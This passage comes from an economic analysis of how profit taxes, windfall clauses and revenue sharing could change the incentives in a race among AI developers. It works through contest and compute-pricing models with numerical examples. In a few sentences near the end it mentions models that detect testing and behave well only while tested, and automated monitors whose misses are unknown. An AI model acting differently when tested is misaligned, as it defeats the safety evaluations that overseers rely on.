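That stops being true when a patron, such as a government, a rich parent company or the founder, is willing to cover the losses. With a 50% tax, 4 units of research would still cost $40bn but would bring in only $20bn on average. A patron willing to lose the other $20bn restores the untaxed level of research. If the patron hands over a budget and expects nothing back, the developer spends all of it, whatever the tax rate.

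Overconfident funders can have the same effect without meaning to lose anything. Suppose they believe a is 1 when it is really 0.5. Under a 50% tax, they will pay for 4 units of research, as much as realistic funders would pay for with no tax. The constraint depends on what funders expect, and they may discover their mistake only after the money is spent.

The model also assumes that a developer decides whether to race before spending anything, but today's frontier developers have already spent tens of billions of dollars. Suppose a developer has done 2 units of research when the government announces its tax, and that new funders have first claim on any winnings. The earlier spending is lost whatever happens, so the new funders need only expect to recover what they add. At a 50% tax rate, they will pay for 2 more units, compared with 4.3 more without a tax. At 80%, which would have stopped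 the developer from starting, they will still pay for 0.7 more. A tax is therefore better at keeping new developers out than at driving existing ones out.

Developers might also race even when they expect to lose money. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models when firms choose to invest in AGI, including the value of waiting. If the winner takes nearly everything, waiting can become so unattractive that firms invest and deploy as fast as possible despite negative expected returns. The paper calls these conditions the "suicide region". Under these conditions, a tax wouldn't keep firms out merely by making the race unprofitable.

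I think the break-even constraint still matters. Companies that depend on outside investors have to persuade them, and OpenAI's difficulty completing its latest funding round suggests that investors' patience is limited. But the effect of the tax depends on how much choice a developer has about whom to ask for funding.

### Prizes for second place

In the basic contest, a developer earns nothing for an AI that falls short of AGI. Naudé and Dimitri also consider an intermediate prize for a system that is valuable but doesn't dominate all others. Both developers can earn this prize, unlike the main one.

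Let the intermediate prize be worth a fraction α of the main one. The chance of getting only this lesser result follows the same formula as before, with d in place of a. The competition coefficient rises to

(a + αd)/c − b

If d = 0.5 and the intermediate prize is worth a fifth of the main one, a lone win-maximiser does 5 units of research instead of 4, and its chance of building AGI rises from 40% to about 42%. The intermediate prize increases effort towards the main prize because the same research serves both. It can also bring in a developer that couldn't otherwise break even. A later paper, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Races as Innovation Contests* (Naudé, Gries and Dimitri, 2024), still singles out second prizes and the competing teams' goals as important to the outcome.

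This makes it odd that Naudé and Dimitri recommend both a tax and an intermediate prize, which governments could offer by buying advanced but non-dominant AI. The two policies work against each other in their formula, since the tax subtracts ta from the expected return to research and the intermediate prize adds αd. If a and d are equal, an untaxed intermediate prize worth half the main prize cancels a 50% tax. A smaller one can bring back a developer that the tax has driven out. At an 80% tax nobody races, but with an untaxed intermediate prize worth a fifth of the main one, a win-maximiser does 1 unit of research and has a 25% chance of building AGI.

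They have a partial answer. They expect a second prize to raise the quality of research, and the higher spending it encourages might leave fewer teams able to compete. A government that buys AI can also put safety requirements in its contracts, and they suggest a tax rate that falls as the AGI becomes friendlier. Combining these measures to reward safe work and penalise unsafe work is coherent, but it depends on the government being able to tell the two apart. The claim about quality also goes beyond the model, in which more research raises the chance of building AGI but doesn't change what kind of AGI it is. They acknowledge that a second prize would make AGI more likely, and public control of it more urgent.

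*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* seems to support the opposite conclusion. In its model, a certain level of prize-sharing through windfall clauses removes the winner-takes-all character of the race and closes the suicide region. But a windfall clause makes coming first less valuable by taking money from the winner. The second prize in the contest leaves the main prize intact, and developers have to do more research to improve their chance of getting it. Governments that want to reward runners-up without speeding up the race should avoid paying them for getting closer to AGI.

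### A lower chance of AGI is different from a safer one

The tax reduces danger in the contest only by making AGI less likely. In the main example, a 50% tax lowers the chance of any AGI from 40% to 30%. If half of the AGIs developers might build would be unsafe, the chance of an unsafe AGI falls from 20% to 15%. But if developers save money by cutting safety work, and the unsafe share rises to two thirds, the chance of an unsafe AGI returns to 20%.

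The reduction may also be only a delay. In the model, the contest happens once, even if nobody succeeds. In reality, a developer that failed could try again. If it could retry on the same terms each time, it would need an average of 2.5 attempts to succeed without a tax and 3.3 with a 50% tax. The extra time could be valuable, but only if someone used it to make AI safer.

The figures in the table also depend on the form of the tax, so they don't apply to profits taxes in general. Under a pure tax on net profit, in which the government also shares losses, the win-maximiser would do 4 units of research at every rate below 100%, because a project that breaks even before such a tax also breaks even after it.

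The model also includes only one government. Suppose a foreign rival has the same a and b but pays $12.5bn for each unit of research, which gives it a competition coefficient of 3. Without a tax, the domestic developer's coefficient of 4 keeps the rival out. A domestic tax above 20% pushes the domestic developer's coefficient below 3, so it leaves, and the rival spends $37.5bn for a 37.5% chance of building AGI. The tax has barely slowed the race, but a foreign developer has replaced the domestic one, which is close to what Senator Rounds fears.

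Naudé and Dimitri acknowledge this limit in their full account of the model, where they point to tax havens and governments competing to offer low taxes. They think countries would ultimately have to coordinate, but they considered this less urgent in the short term because only a handful of countries carried out most advanced AI research. Negotiations are somewhat easier when fewer governments have to agree, but that doesn't help if the two that matter most are rivals.

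### Whether a smaller field races less

Naudé and Dimitri estimated that perhaps half a dozen teams could seriously compete for AGI, partly because Amazon, IBM and Google dominated US patent applications in machine learning. Patents turned out to be a poor guide to who would lead, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among those three, but the estimate still looks reasonable. If the field is already that small, there are few developers for a tax to keep out.

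In the basic contest, the number of identical win-maximisers also doesn't affect the total amount of research or the chance of AGI. Two developers with a coefficient of 4 do 4 units of research between them. If one leaves, the other expands to do all 4 units itself, so the total chance of AGI stays at 40%.

A moderate tax also doesn't necessarily push anyone out of the race. Suppose the domestic developer from the last example is a profit-maximiser, the weaker rival is still a win-maximiser, and both now pay the same tax. Without the tax, the domestic developer does 0.8 units of research and the rival does 2.2. The domestic developer is stronger but holds back to protect its profit, which leaves room for the rival. A 50% tax reduces their research to 0.4 and 0.6 units, but both stay in the race. The rival leaves only when the rate reaches about 69%.

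A tax would more easily reduce the number of developers if frontier research had a high minimum cost. In the contest, a developer can compete with as little research as it likes, but real developers need enormous numbers of chips to compete at all. If the identical win-maximisers from earlier, with a coefficient of 4, each needed at least 1.5 units, or $15bn, to take part, two of them could compete without a tax. Only one could compete with a tax above 20%, and none could with a tax above 50%. These rates are much lower than the 80% needed before, so I find this version of the argument the most plausible for new entrants.

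Whether it would help to have fewer developers depends on how many remain. In the race model from the previous section that varies the prize, Gan also varies the number of companies:

| Companies | Share of compute spent on capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

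In this model, four companies already put everything except their fixed safety budgets into capability research, so adding a fifth can't make them go faster. A tax that reduced the field from five to four would therefore achieve nothing, while one that reduced it from three to two would cut the risk by 22 percentage points. But the third company is likely to have large resources and committed backers, so it would be much harder to deter than the fifth.

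These figures are based on the assumption that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of companies. Gan also considers the case in which each company adds its own danger. The companies may then do less capability research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in his examples.

He also assumes that when a company disappears, its compute does too. In practice, the remaining developers would probably buy its chips and hire its engineers. That wouldn't necessarily cancel the benefit. Gan cites Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), who find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts them towards speed. By the same logic, companies that took over a failed rival's chips might use a larger share of them for safety.

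Two developers can still race dangerously, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh compare two competing firms with a monopolist that weighs the same profits against the same risk of disaster. The competing firms always take the technology at least as far as the monopolist would, and often further. When each firm can immediately see that the other has stopped, there is a limit to how far they go. But a firm may learn of its rival's decision only after a delay, and may suspect that the rival will never stop. In a version of the model where both firms would prefer to stop together immediately, enough suspicion makes them race until disaster strikes. If a tax drove out all but two developers, those two would still have the same reason to distrust each other.

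## Who receives the tax revenue

A tax on AI profits narrows the gap between winning and losing the race by taking money from the winner. If the government gives some of that money to the losers, it can narrow the gap further. How well this works depends on where the money goes and on whether rivals believe years in advance that they will get it.

The race formula can include such payments. As before, a safe system gives every developer a benefit G, and the winner also gets a prize P, on which it pays tax at rate t. Suppose that each developer, including the winner, now receives a share φ of the revenue. Losing is then worth G + φtP and winning is worth G + P(1 − t) + φtP, so the gap becomes

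e = P(1 − t) / (G + P(1 − t) + φtP)

In the earlier example with an enormous prize (G = 1 and P = 99), a 50% tax barely reduced the risk of disaster. The table shows how the risk changes when two developers get some of the revenue from that tax, with μ = 1.

| Share of the revenue | Gap e | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to either developer | 0.98 | 49% | 66% |
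| 10% to each | 0.89 | 44% | 63% |
| 10% to the loser only | 0.88 | 43% | 62% |
| 50% to each | 0.66 | 24% | 51% |
| 50% to the loser only | 0.49 | 0% | 41% |

If nobody knows any developer's capability, giving each developer half the revenue lowers the risk from 49% to 24%. Without sharing, the tax rate would have to reach 98% to do the same. The improvement is smaller if everyone knows every developer's capability.

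When both developers receive the same payment, the winner is still 49.5 better off than the loser. The risk falls only because a disaster would destroy the payment too, so both have more to lose. Paying both developers equally would change nothing in the invented case at the start, because rushing there costs a fixed $6bn. Paying only the loser would help. A 30% tax on the $100bn prize would not stop the rush by itself, since a 10-point increase in the chance of winning $70bn is worth $7bn. But if the loser receives half of the $30bn in revenue, winning is only $55bn better than losing. Rushing then gains a developer $5.5bn and costs $6bn, so both take care.

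Sharing the revenue is less effective when there are more competitors, because five developers can receive at most a fifth each. With the same enormous prize and no information, splitting all the revenue among five lowers the risk only from 80% to 76%. Sharing is also less effective if developers doubt that they will be paid. If two developers think there is a one-in-five chance that the government will pay each of them the promised half, the promise is worth no more to each than a guaranteed 10% of the revenue.

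### Paying developers to race or to stop

A payment to the losers could also attract developers to the race. Suppose that two developers must each spend $40bn to compete for the $100bn prize, and each has an even chance of winning it. If the government takes half of the prize and spends it elsewhere, each developer can expect to lose $15bn (25 − 40), so one of them should drop out. If the government instead splits the revenue between the developers that finish the race, each can expect a profit of $10bn, and both stay, as they would without the tax.

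If the government instead promises each of the two developers a quarter of the prize whether or not it keeps racing, one that drops out while its rival carries on gets $25bn at no cost, more than the $10bn it could expect by staying in. So anyone who wants to use tax revenue to slow the race should fix the list of recipients in advance and pay them even if they stop. Otherwise, the money increases research, as the second prize does in Naudé and Dimitri's contest.

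A legislature seems unlikely to pay an AI company billions of dollars for losing the race. Most proposals would give the money to good causes or to the public, so rivals would benefit only indirectly.

### The windfall clause

The best-known proposal for sharing AI profits is voluntary. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was the first to suggest it, according to the EA Forum's reference entry *Windfall Clause*. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagined companies promising that any profits above perhaps a trillion dollars a year would go to all of humanity. He thought states could make a similar promise about their national income.

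O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, developed the idea into a contract that a company could sign. The amount it owes depends on its profit before tax as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In their illustrative schedule, the company gives away:

- nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world product
- 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%
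- 20% of profits between 1% and 10%
- 50% of anything above that

A company whose profits equaled 2% of world product would give away about a tenth of them. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the 20% bracket. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of world product.

These terms are much milder than the taxes in the earlier examples. If world product is $120trn, the winner of a $100bn prize would owe nothing, even if it earned the whole prize in one year. A company earning $12trn a year would give away only about 18%. The high threshold has one advantage, since in Gan's model a levy that spares ordinary business profits slows the race more than one that takes the same fraction of all profits.

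O'Keefe and colleagues want the clause to compensate people who lose their jobs, reduce inequality, make the transition to advanced AI less turbulent, and encourage companies to develop AI for the common good. They don't list slowing a race among their motives. They also argue that the clause would hardly reduce the incentive to innovate, because windfall profits are so unlikely. In one of their examples, a company has a 1% chance of earning $5trn a year from 2060, and would then have to donate $488bn a year. Discounted at 10% a year, that obligation costs the company about $650m today. Such a small cost makes the clause easy to sign but gives the company little reason to slow down.

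The clause could have more effect later. If the company came to believe it was about to earn those profits, the same obligation would cost it trillions. It would be much less willing to sign by then, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues consider the project urgent.

They also discuss the objection that investors would move their money to companies that haven't signed. More public-spirited companies would then find it harder to raise money, and a less public-spirited one would be more likely to win. They suggest that a signatory could pay what it owes in shares instead of cash, then sell new investors preferred shares with a prior claim on windfall profits, so that the donation wouldn't reduce those investors' returns. They call this only their best current answer, and say the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates perverse incentives.

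Exempting new shares from the clause helps a company raise money, but it makes the clause less useful for slowing the race. New investors who expect their full return have no reason to invest less. A company could also escape most of its obligation by selling exempt shares. Suppose the clause takes half of the profits belonging to the first 100 shares. If the company later sells 300 exempt shares, the clause takes only 12.5% of total profit. A compulsory tax avoids this problem at home because no domestic competitor is exempt, although investors can still put their money into foreign companies.

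### A race in which everyone signs

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) deals with the investor problem by assuming that the clause binds nobody until every competitor has signed. It adds the clause to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model and focuses on the case where everyone knows everyone's capability during the race.

The winner gives away a share of its prize, which can be called t because it works like a tax. What matters next is how the firms feel about the donation. Bova and colleagues measure this with a number, here called w. If w is 0, a firm is as happy for the money to go to good causes as to win and keep it. If w is 1, it considers the donation as bad as a disaster. Signing changes the gap from e to

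e × (1 − t) / (1 − wt)

The gap therefore shrinks as long as w is below 1. If w equals 1, as it would for firms that care only about their own profits and get nothing from the donation, the two brackets cancel and the firms are no more careful than before. In this model, the clause makes firms more careful because they care to some extent about what happens to the money.

For example, if two firms with μ = 1 and e = 1 regard a donation as 30% as bad as a disaster, and both pledge half the prize, the gap falls to 0.59 and the risk of disaster falls from 67% to 47%. Each firm's expected payoff also rises from 0.17 to 0.32, where 1 is the value of a certain, safe win, because the firm values the extra safety more than the money it might have to give away.

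Bova and colleagues also ask when firms would agree to pledge the entire prize. Winning would then bring no advantage, so every firm would take every precaution and receive 1 − w for certain. In their standard example (two firms, μ = 2 and e = 0.5), a firm can expect about 0.58 without a clause, so it should sign if w is below about 0.42. In the more dangerous race above, it should sign even if w is as high as 0.83, because firms have more safety to gain.

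Developers may still be willing to sign the pledge after they learn who is ahead. Suppose the leader would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.5, and w is 0.4. A pledge of 62.5% is just enough to make the leader fully safe, and it raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.75. A leader so far ahead that it would take every precaution anyway gains nothing by signing.

These results suggest that the clause would appeal to companies more than a tax usually does. But everyone must sign it, so a single company or state laboratory can block it. The model also has only one winner, assumes that the winner will pay, and leaves out the investors who fund the race. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, and they leave competitors other than firms to future work.

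### Who controls the donations

The model also assumes that winners and losers feel the same way about the donated money. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a 2023 forum post, gives a reason to doubt this. The post accepts that a clause could calm the race if it made first place less rewarding and second place more so, but predicts that the clause would make the race worse if the winner's managers choose which causes receive the money.

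Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of the winning company. Without a clause, she controls 10% of the profits. Under a clause that commits half the profits to donations, she keeps 5% and directs another 50% to causes she supports. She can't spend the donated money on herself, but she may care more about her political causes than about personal luxuries. A rival executive who hates those causes has even more reason to stop her from winning.

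The model of Bova and colleagues can represent this by giving the winner and the loser different values of w. If e is 0.5 and the pledge is half the prize, a winner that values the donations as much as its own money gets 1, and a loser that considers them worthless gets 0.25. The gap between them rises from 0.5 to 0.75, which raises the risk of disaster from 42% to 56% with two firms and μ = 1.

One reader of the post replied that the money would go to a trust outside the company's control, as in the designs that O'Keefe and colleagues sketch. The author answered that no company was known to have set up a legally binding trust of this kind, and that managers would probably have a lot of influence over its makeup. The author proposed that all companies name the same beneficiaries in advance. This would make the winner and the loser feel more alike about the money, and any clause meant to slow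 the race should require it.

### Domestic dividends and foreign rivals

The public wealth funds that American politicians and companies proposed in 2026 specify their beneficiaries in advance, but include only Americans. The head of a losing American developer would get the same $1,000 or so a year from Senator Sanders's fund as everyone else, which is negligible compared with the prize. OpenAI's proposed wealth fund and the Treasury secretary's investment accounts for children would also do little to compensate a loser. In the formula, φ is therefore almost zero for an American rival and exactly zero for a foreign one.

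Suppose an American developer leads a foreign one by 0.4 in the race with a prize of 99 and a shared benefit of 1. The American developer would pay a 50% tax if it won, but the foreign developer would not. For the foreign developer, winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 1, so its gap is 0.99. The American developer can therefore choose a safety level of only about 0.4 without provoking a gamble, and the risk of disaster is 60%. Paying the revenue to Americans leaves that risk unchanged. If half the revenue went to the foreign developer, losing would be worth almost 26 to it and the risk would fall to 46%.

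A domestic dividend might even intensify international competition. American voters who receive annual payments from American AI companies have a financial reason to want those companies to beat foreign ones. A politician who proposed slowing the American companies down would have to explain to voters why their payments might shrink.

Payments that cross borders could do more. O'Keefe and colleagues propose, as one design, a trust that benefits every living person equally. About 17% of the money would go to people in China and about 4% to Americans. This would do almost nothing for a losing Chinese company, but it might matter to the Chinese government. If that government valued a dollar paid to its citizens as much as a dollar won by its own laboratory, a global dividend from the 50% tax would lower the risk in the last example from 60% to 56%. For this small improvement, Congress would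 have to send about four times as much money to people in China as to Americans.

O'Keefe and colleagues didn't expect a legally enforceable tax with global distribution to be politically feasible, which is one reason they preferred a voluntary clause. A rival government would also have to believe that the payments would continue during a crisis. To address this, O'Keefe and colleagues suggested setting up several trusts in countries that are unlikely to seize the money, with a way to cut off any trust that becomes corrupt. This would help, but a government that fears an American victory partly because of what America might do with its power would probably give the promise little weight.

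### Owning part of a rival

Developers could also share the prize by owning shares in each other. If each of two developers owns a quarter of the other, the winner's shareholders keep three quarters of the prize and the loser's shareholders get the rest. A 50% tax with half the revenue going to each developer would leave the same gap between winner and loser. In the example with a prize of 99 and no information, stakes of a quarter lower the risk of disaster from 49.5% to 24%, while stakes of a tenth lower it only to 43%.

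Developers can share profits without a government collecting or distributing anything. Some of this sharing can happen through the stock market, since a rival's shareholders can buy shares in Alphabet, which is publicly traded. Anyone with an index fund already owns parts of several developers. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that executives of losing companies can take some comfort from such investments, and that a windfall clause would reduce that comfort. A tax on the winner would do the same unless the losers got some of the revenue.

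Large cross-holdings would probably face antitrust objections, because companies that own much of each other also have less reason to compete on price. The holdings might not change decisions about speed and safety either, because executives make those decisions, and their pay and reputation usually depend on their own company's success. A founder with a controlling vote can ignore shareholders who would be happy for a rival to win.

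A public fund could overcome this by owning part of every developer and voting its shares. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a fund that would buy shares in AI companies and divide the votes among its beneficiaries, perhaps everyone in the world. They warn that the shares would be extremely expensive and that companies often have defences against anyone acquiring more than 10–15%. Alphabet's corporate structure would make it impossible to buy a meaningful stake.

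Sanders's bill would avoid the cost by taking the shares as a tax. His commission would hold half the stock of every large AI company in the country, so it would have little financial reason to care which one won. It could vote for all of them to slow down together, and if one company's delay sent business to another, the public would lose much less. This seems a more promising way to slow the domestic race than the $1,000 dividend. But the commission would own no stake in Chinese laboratories, so it would still lose money if one overtook the American companies.

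## Why it matters whether costs can be deducted

Most of the examples so far have treated the tax as a cut from the winner's prize. But developers also spend money on the race, and a tax that lets them deduct those costs gives them a very different incentive from one that doesn't.

Suppose a developer expects that spending an extra $10bn on research would add $12bn to its winnings. Without a tax it gains $2bn, so it spends the money. A 50% tax on winnings leaves it with $6bn in return for its $10bn, so it drops the plan. A 50% tax on net profit, with the state also sharing any losses, still leaves it with $6bn, but the state pays $5bn of the cost. The developer gains $1bn and goes ahead.

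For a real company the difference would be large. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3bn in the first half of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation*. A 50% tax on that revenue would have taken $8.1bn, nearly as much as the company's entire bill for computing power, which was about $8.9bn according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Under a 50% tax on net profit, with the government sharing losses, Anthropic would have received about $350m, half of its operating loss.

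### How each tax changes the cost of racing

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race in which developers have to buy computing power, or compute. Each developer buys an amount X at a price r per unit and divides it between safety and performance. Its expected payoff is

σq − (1 − σ)d − rX

The prize is worth 1, and every other amount is a fraction of it. The developer wins with probability q, which is its share of all developers' total performance. The probability that nobody causes a disaster is σ. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and the developer also loses d. The last term is the developer's compute bill, which it pays whatever happens.

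Jensen and colleagues study changes in the price of compute and leave taxes out. The following two derivations are this reference's own. Under a tax on winnings, the developer keeps 1 − t of the prize but pays for compute and disasters in full:

(1 − t)σq − (1 − σ)d − rX

Dividing the whole expression by 1 − t doesn't change which choice is best for the developer, and it makes the effect of the tax easier to see:

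σq − (1 − σ) × d/(1 − t) − X × r/(1 − t)

With a tax rate of t, the developer behaves as if the prize were untaxed but compute and disasters each cost 1/(1 − t) times as much. A 50% tax therefore has the same effect on its behavior as doubling both the price of compute and the cost of a disaster.

Under a tax on net profit with losses shared, the state also pays a share t of the compute bill. The payoff is (1 − t)(σq − rX) − (1 − σ)d, and the same division gives

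σq − (1 − σ) × d/(1 − t) − rX

If developers can deduct what they spend on compute, its effective price returns to r, as it was without the tax. Only the cost of disaster then weighs more heavily than it did without the tax, because the state takes part of the prize but bears none of that cost.

The tax's effect then depends largely on what d consists of. A founder can't deduct a ruined reputation, a prison sentence or her own death. But if d is compensation to victims and the company can deduct it, the state bears the same share of it as it takes of profits. Then (1 − t) multiplies the whole payoff, and the developer makes the same choices it would make without a tax. The same happens if d is zero.

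Because r is a price relative to the prize, a bigger prize has the same effect as cheaper compute. Doubling the prize would cancel a 50% tax on winnings. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Current revenue is a poor stand-in for the prize, but a tax on receipts would have to be about 81% to offset a change of that size.

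### When dearer compute makes the race safer

It may seem obvious that a developer with less compute is less dangerous. However, safety work needs compute too. Jensen and colleagues write Xp for the compute that goes into performance and Xs for the compute that goes into safety. Performance is

p = B × Xp^β

and safety is

s = A × Xs^α / p^θ

Here s is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β measure how much safety and performance respond to extra compute. If α is 0.5, quadrupling the safety compute doubles the odds. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds unless the developer does more safety work.

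Suppose a developer doubles both kinds of compute. Its odds of safety change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5, they rise by 19% if θ is 0.5, stay the same if θ is 1 and fall by 16% if θ is 1.5. When compute becomes dearer and developers buy less of both kinds, these effects go into reverse. Jensen and colleagues find that for identical developers, a higher compute price makes the outcome safer only if

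θ > α/β

With α = β = 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. Below it, more expensive compute makes the outcome more dangerous, because developers' cuts to safety work add more risk than their less capable systems remove.

The table applies both taxes to two identical developers that can each cause a disaster. It is this reference's own calculation, again with α = β = 0.5. The other constants are chosen so that each developer has an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster without a tax, which makes the total risk 36%.

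| θ | Extra cost of disaster, d | Risk without a tax | Risk with a 50% tax on winnings | Risk with a 50% tax on net profit, losses shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 36% | 39% | 36% |
| 1 | 0 | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 36% | 34% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 36% | 36% | 33% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 36% | 31% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 36% | 28% | 29% |

In the first three rows, developers lose only the prize if there is a disaster. The tax on winnings cuts their purchases of compute by about half in each of these rows, so it slows them down. But the risk hardly changes, and it rises slightly if θ is 0.5. The tax on net profit changes neither the amount of compute nor the risk.

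If a disaster causes an additional loss worth a quarter of the prize, the tax on net profit does make the race safer. With θ = 1, developers buy 23% more compute for safety and 16% less for performance, and their total purchases rise by 7%. The tax on winnings results in the same 31% risk with 46% less compute in total. With θ = 0.5, the tax on net profit makes the race safer than the tax on winnings does, because it encourages care without making safety work more expensive.

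As in the earlier models, an enormous prize weakens the effect. If the prize were ten times as large and a disaster still cost the same amount, d would be only 0.025. With θ = 1 and the same starting risk, the tax on net profit would then lower the risk from 36% to 35%.

### How fast safety gets harder

Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI, but we can think about it in terms of budgets. If θ is above α/β, a developer has to spend a growing share of its compute on safety to stay equally safe as its systems improve. Jensen's own summary of the paper, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, states the condition in roughly this form.

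Suppose a developer uses 6% of its research compute for safety and then increases its performance compute tenfold. With α = β and θ = 1.5, it needs 32 times as much safety compute as before to stay equally safe, so the share used for safety has to rise to 17%. With θ = 0.5 instead, it needs only about three times as much, and the share can fall to 2%.

Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic's actual share was about 6% in a sample week in July 2026, or 12% for research carried out by AI. These figures are conservative, since Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, and one week of data can't show whether the share has to grow. Anthropic plans to publish such measures regularly, but even a long series would show only what the company spent. Estimating θ would also require knowing whether its systems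 had become safer or more dangerous in the meantime.

Some evidence suggests that compute can contribute a lot to safety. In an Anthropic demonstration in April 2026, nine AI agents spent a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute on an open-ended safety research problem. They closed 97% of the performance gap on the task, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If most safety research worked like this, α would be high. More capable systems would also be better safety researchers, which would lower θ. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 result in the same direction, in which helpful and harmless language models improved similarly as they grew.

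But the agents had a clear gap to close, and it is harder to tell whether a very capable system is safe. Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that a model may detect when someone is testing it, and called this a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess safety. The company also said that unexpected capabilities may emerge in training and become apparent only after release, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Both problems seem likely to get worse as models improve, which would make θ high.

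Some safety work also depends on people's time, and buying more chips doesn't give a developer more of it. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Automated monitoring relieves part of the burden. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a system that screened more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August, and a second system that passed about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. People can keep up with what the monitors flag, but we can't tell from these figures how much the monitors miss.

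Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* reports that more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement warning of a "real risk" that capabilities will advance faster than the ability to understand or control AI systems. This is informed opinion, but "real risk" could mean anything from 5% to 50%.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes something close to a high θ. In its model, danger rises with capability, while safety knowledge depends on the share of compute devoted to safety, not the amount. Extra compute at fixed shares therefore speeds up capability but not safety. Gan chose these assumptions for a scenario, so they aren't independent evidence for a high θ.

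The value of θ is probably above the threshold for the most worrying dangers, such as systems that behave well only while someone is testing them, but it could easily be below the threshold for more ordinary failures. A tax on winnings might then reduce the risk of losing control of AI while making everyday products somewhat less reliable. The tax would also make safety researchers harder to afford, since it takes part of the return on salaries as well as on chips.

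### When only some developers can use the deduction

An ordinary corporate tax falls between the two derivations, because a company with losses has to wait for a profit before it can use its deductions. It usually earns no interest while it waits, and if the profit never comes the deductions are worthless. Let λ be the fraction of a deduction's full value that a developer expects to receive. Extending the derivation above, the developer acts as if the price of compute were

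r × (1 − λt)/(1 − t)

If λ is 1, the tax doesn't change the price. If λ is 0, the developer is in the same position as under a tax on winnings.

Suppose a start-up expects to wait five years for its first taxable profit, gives itself a three-in-four chance of reaching it, and discounts the future at 10% a year. Its λ is then about 0.47, so the US tax rate of 21% acts like a 14% rise in the price of compute, and a 50% rate acts like a 53% rise. Alphabet and Meta can deduct their AI costs from this year's profits in other businesses, so their λ is close to 1 and the tax would have little effect on their effective price of compute. The faster write-offs now in US law also help most when a company has profits from which to deduct its costs.

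Anthropic and OpenAI don't yet have profits to deduct compute costs from, so a corporate tax with a single rate would in effect make compute cheaper for the established technology companies than for the independent laboratories.

A windfall tax with a high threshold would extend the disadvantage to more developers, because only the winner would have enough profit to use its deductions. A developer with an even chance of winning would therefore have a λ of at most one half. If the prize were much larger than the threshold, a 50% windfall tax would affect that developer like a rise of at least 50% in the price of compute.

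Jensen and colleagues also consider developers who face different compute prices. In one example, they hold one developer's price fixed and lower the other's. Unless θ is low, the race becomes more dangerous at first, because a developer with a modest advantage still has to compete and its rival may cut corners to try to catch up. But as the second developer's compute becomes almost free, the probability of a safe outcome approaches 100%, because that developer can win easily while still spending heavily on safety, and its rival has little hope of catching up.

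A 50% corporate tax would give Alphabet an effective discount of about 35% relative to the start-up in the example. This is smaller than the 50% discount on compute that Jensen and colleagues use to represent a modest subsidy, and far smaller than the overwhelming advantage that makes the race safe.

It also matters which developer gets the discount. Jensen and colleagues consider a race in which one developer gets twice as much performance as its rival from the same compute. When θ is moderately high, helping this stronger developer is safer than helping the weaker one, because a wider gap relieves the pressure on the leader. In that case, a corporate tax, which favors Alphabet, might do some good if Alphabet were ahead. If Anthropic or OpenAI were ahead, the tax would help the runner-up close the gap. When θ is higher still, it is safest to help neither developer. When θ is low and either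 developer can cause a disaster, it is safer to help the weaker one.

Giving better tax treatment to whichever developer seems more responsible can also backfire. If the careful developer gets cheaper compute, its rival may cut corners to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for the extra danger. Jensen and colleagues find that helping the careful developer is reliably better when only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival believes that safety is trivially easy. If "careful" instead means expecting a disaster to be worse, it is often safer to help the less careful developer, because competitive pressure affects that developer more.

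Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computing the equilibrium for many combinations of values, not by proving them. They describe the claims as robust observations about the model rather than strict mathematical results. The first claim has stronger support than the rest, at least for two identical developers with independent risks, α = β = 0.5 and θ no lower than zero, because the compute price then enters the equilibrium equation only as r^(θ − 1), and safety rises with the price only when θ is above 1.

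Developers in the model also can't enter or leave the race. A tax can change how they spend their money but can't cause them to drop out, which was its main effect in Naudé and Dimitri's contest. The model also assumes that developers gain nothing from building advanced AI sooner except a better chance of beating their rivals. In reality, new AI models bring in revenue immediately. Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that staying competitive required a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases, according to The Indian Express. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that if performance has value of its own, even a very large advantage might not make the leader safe.

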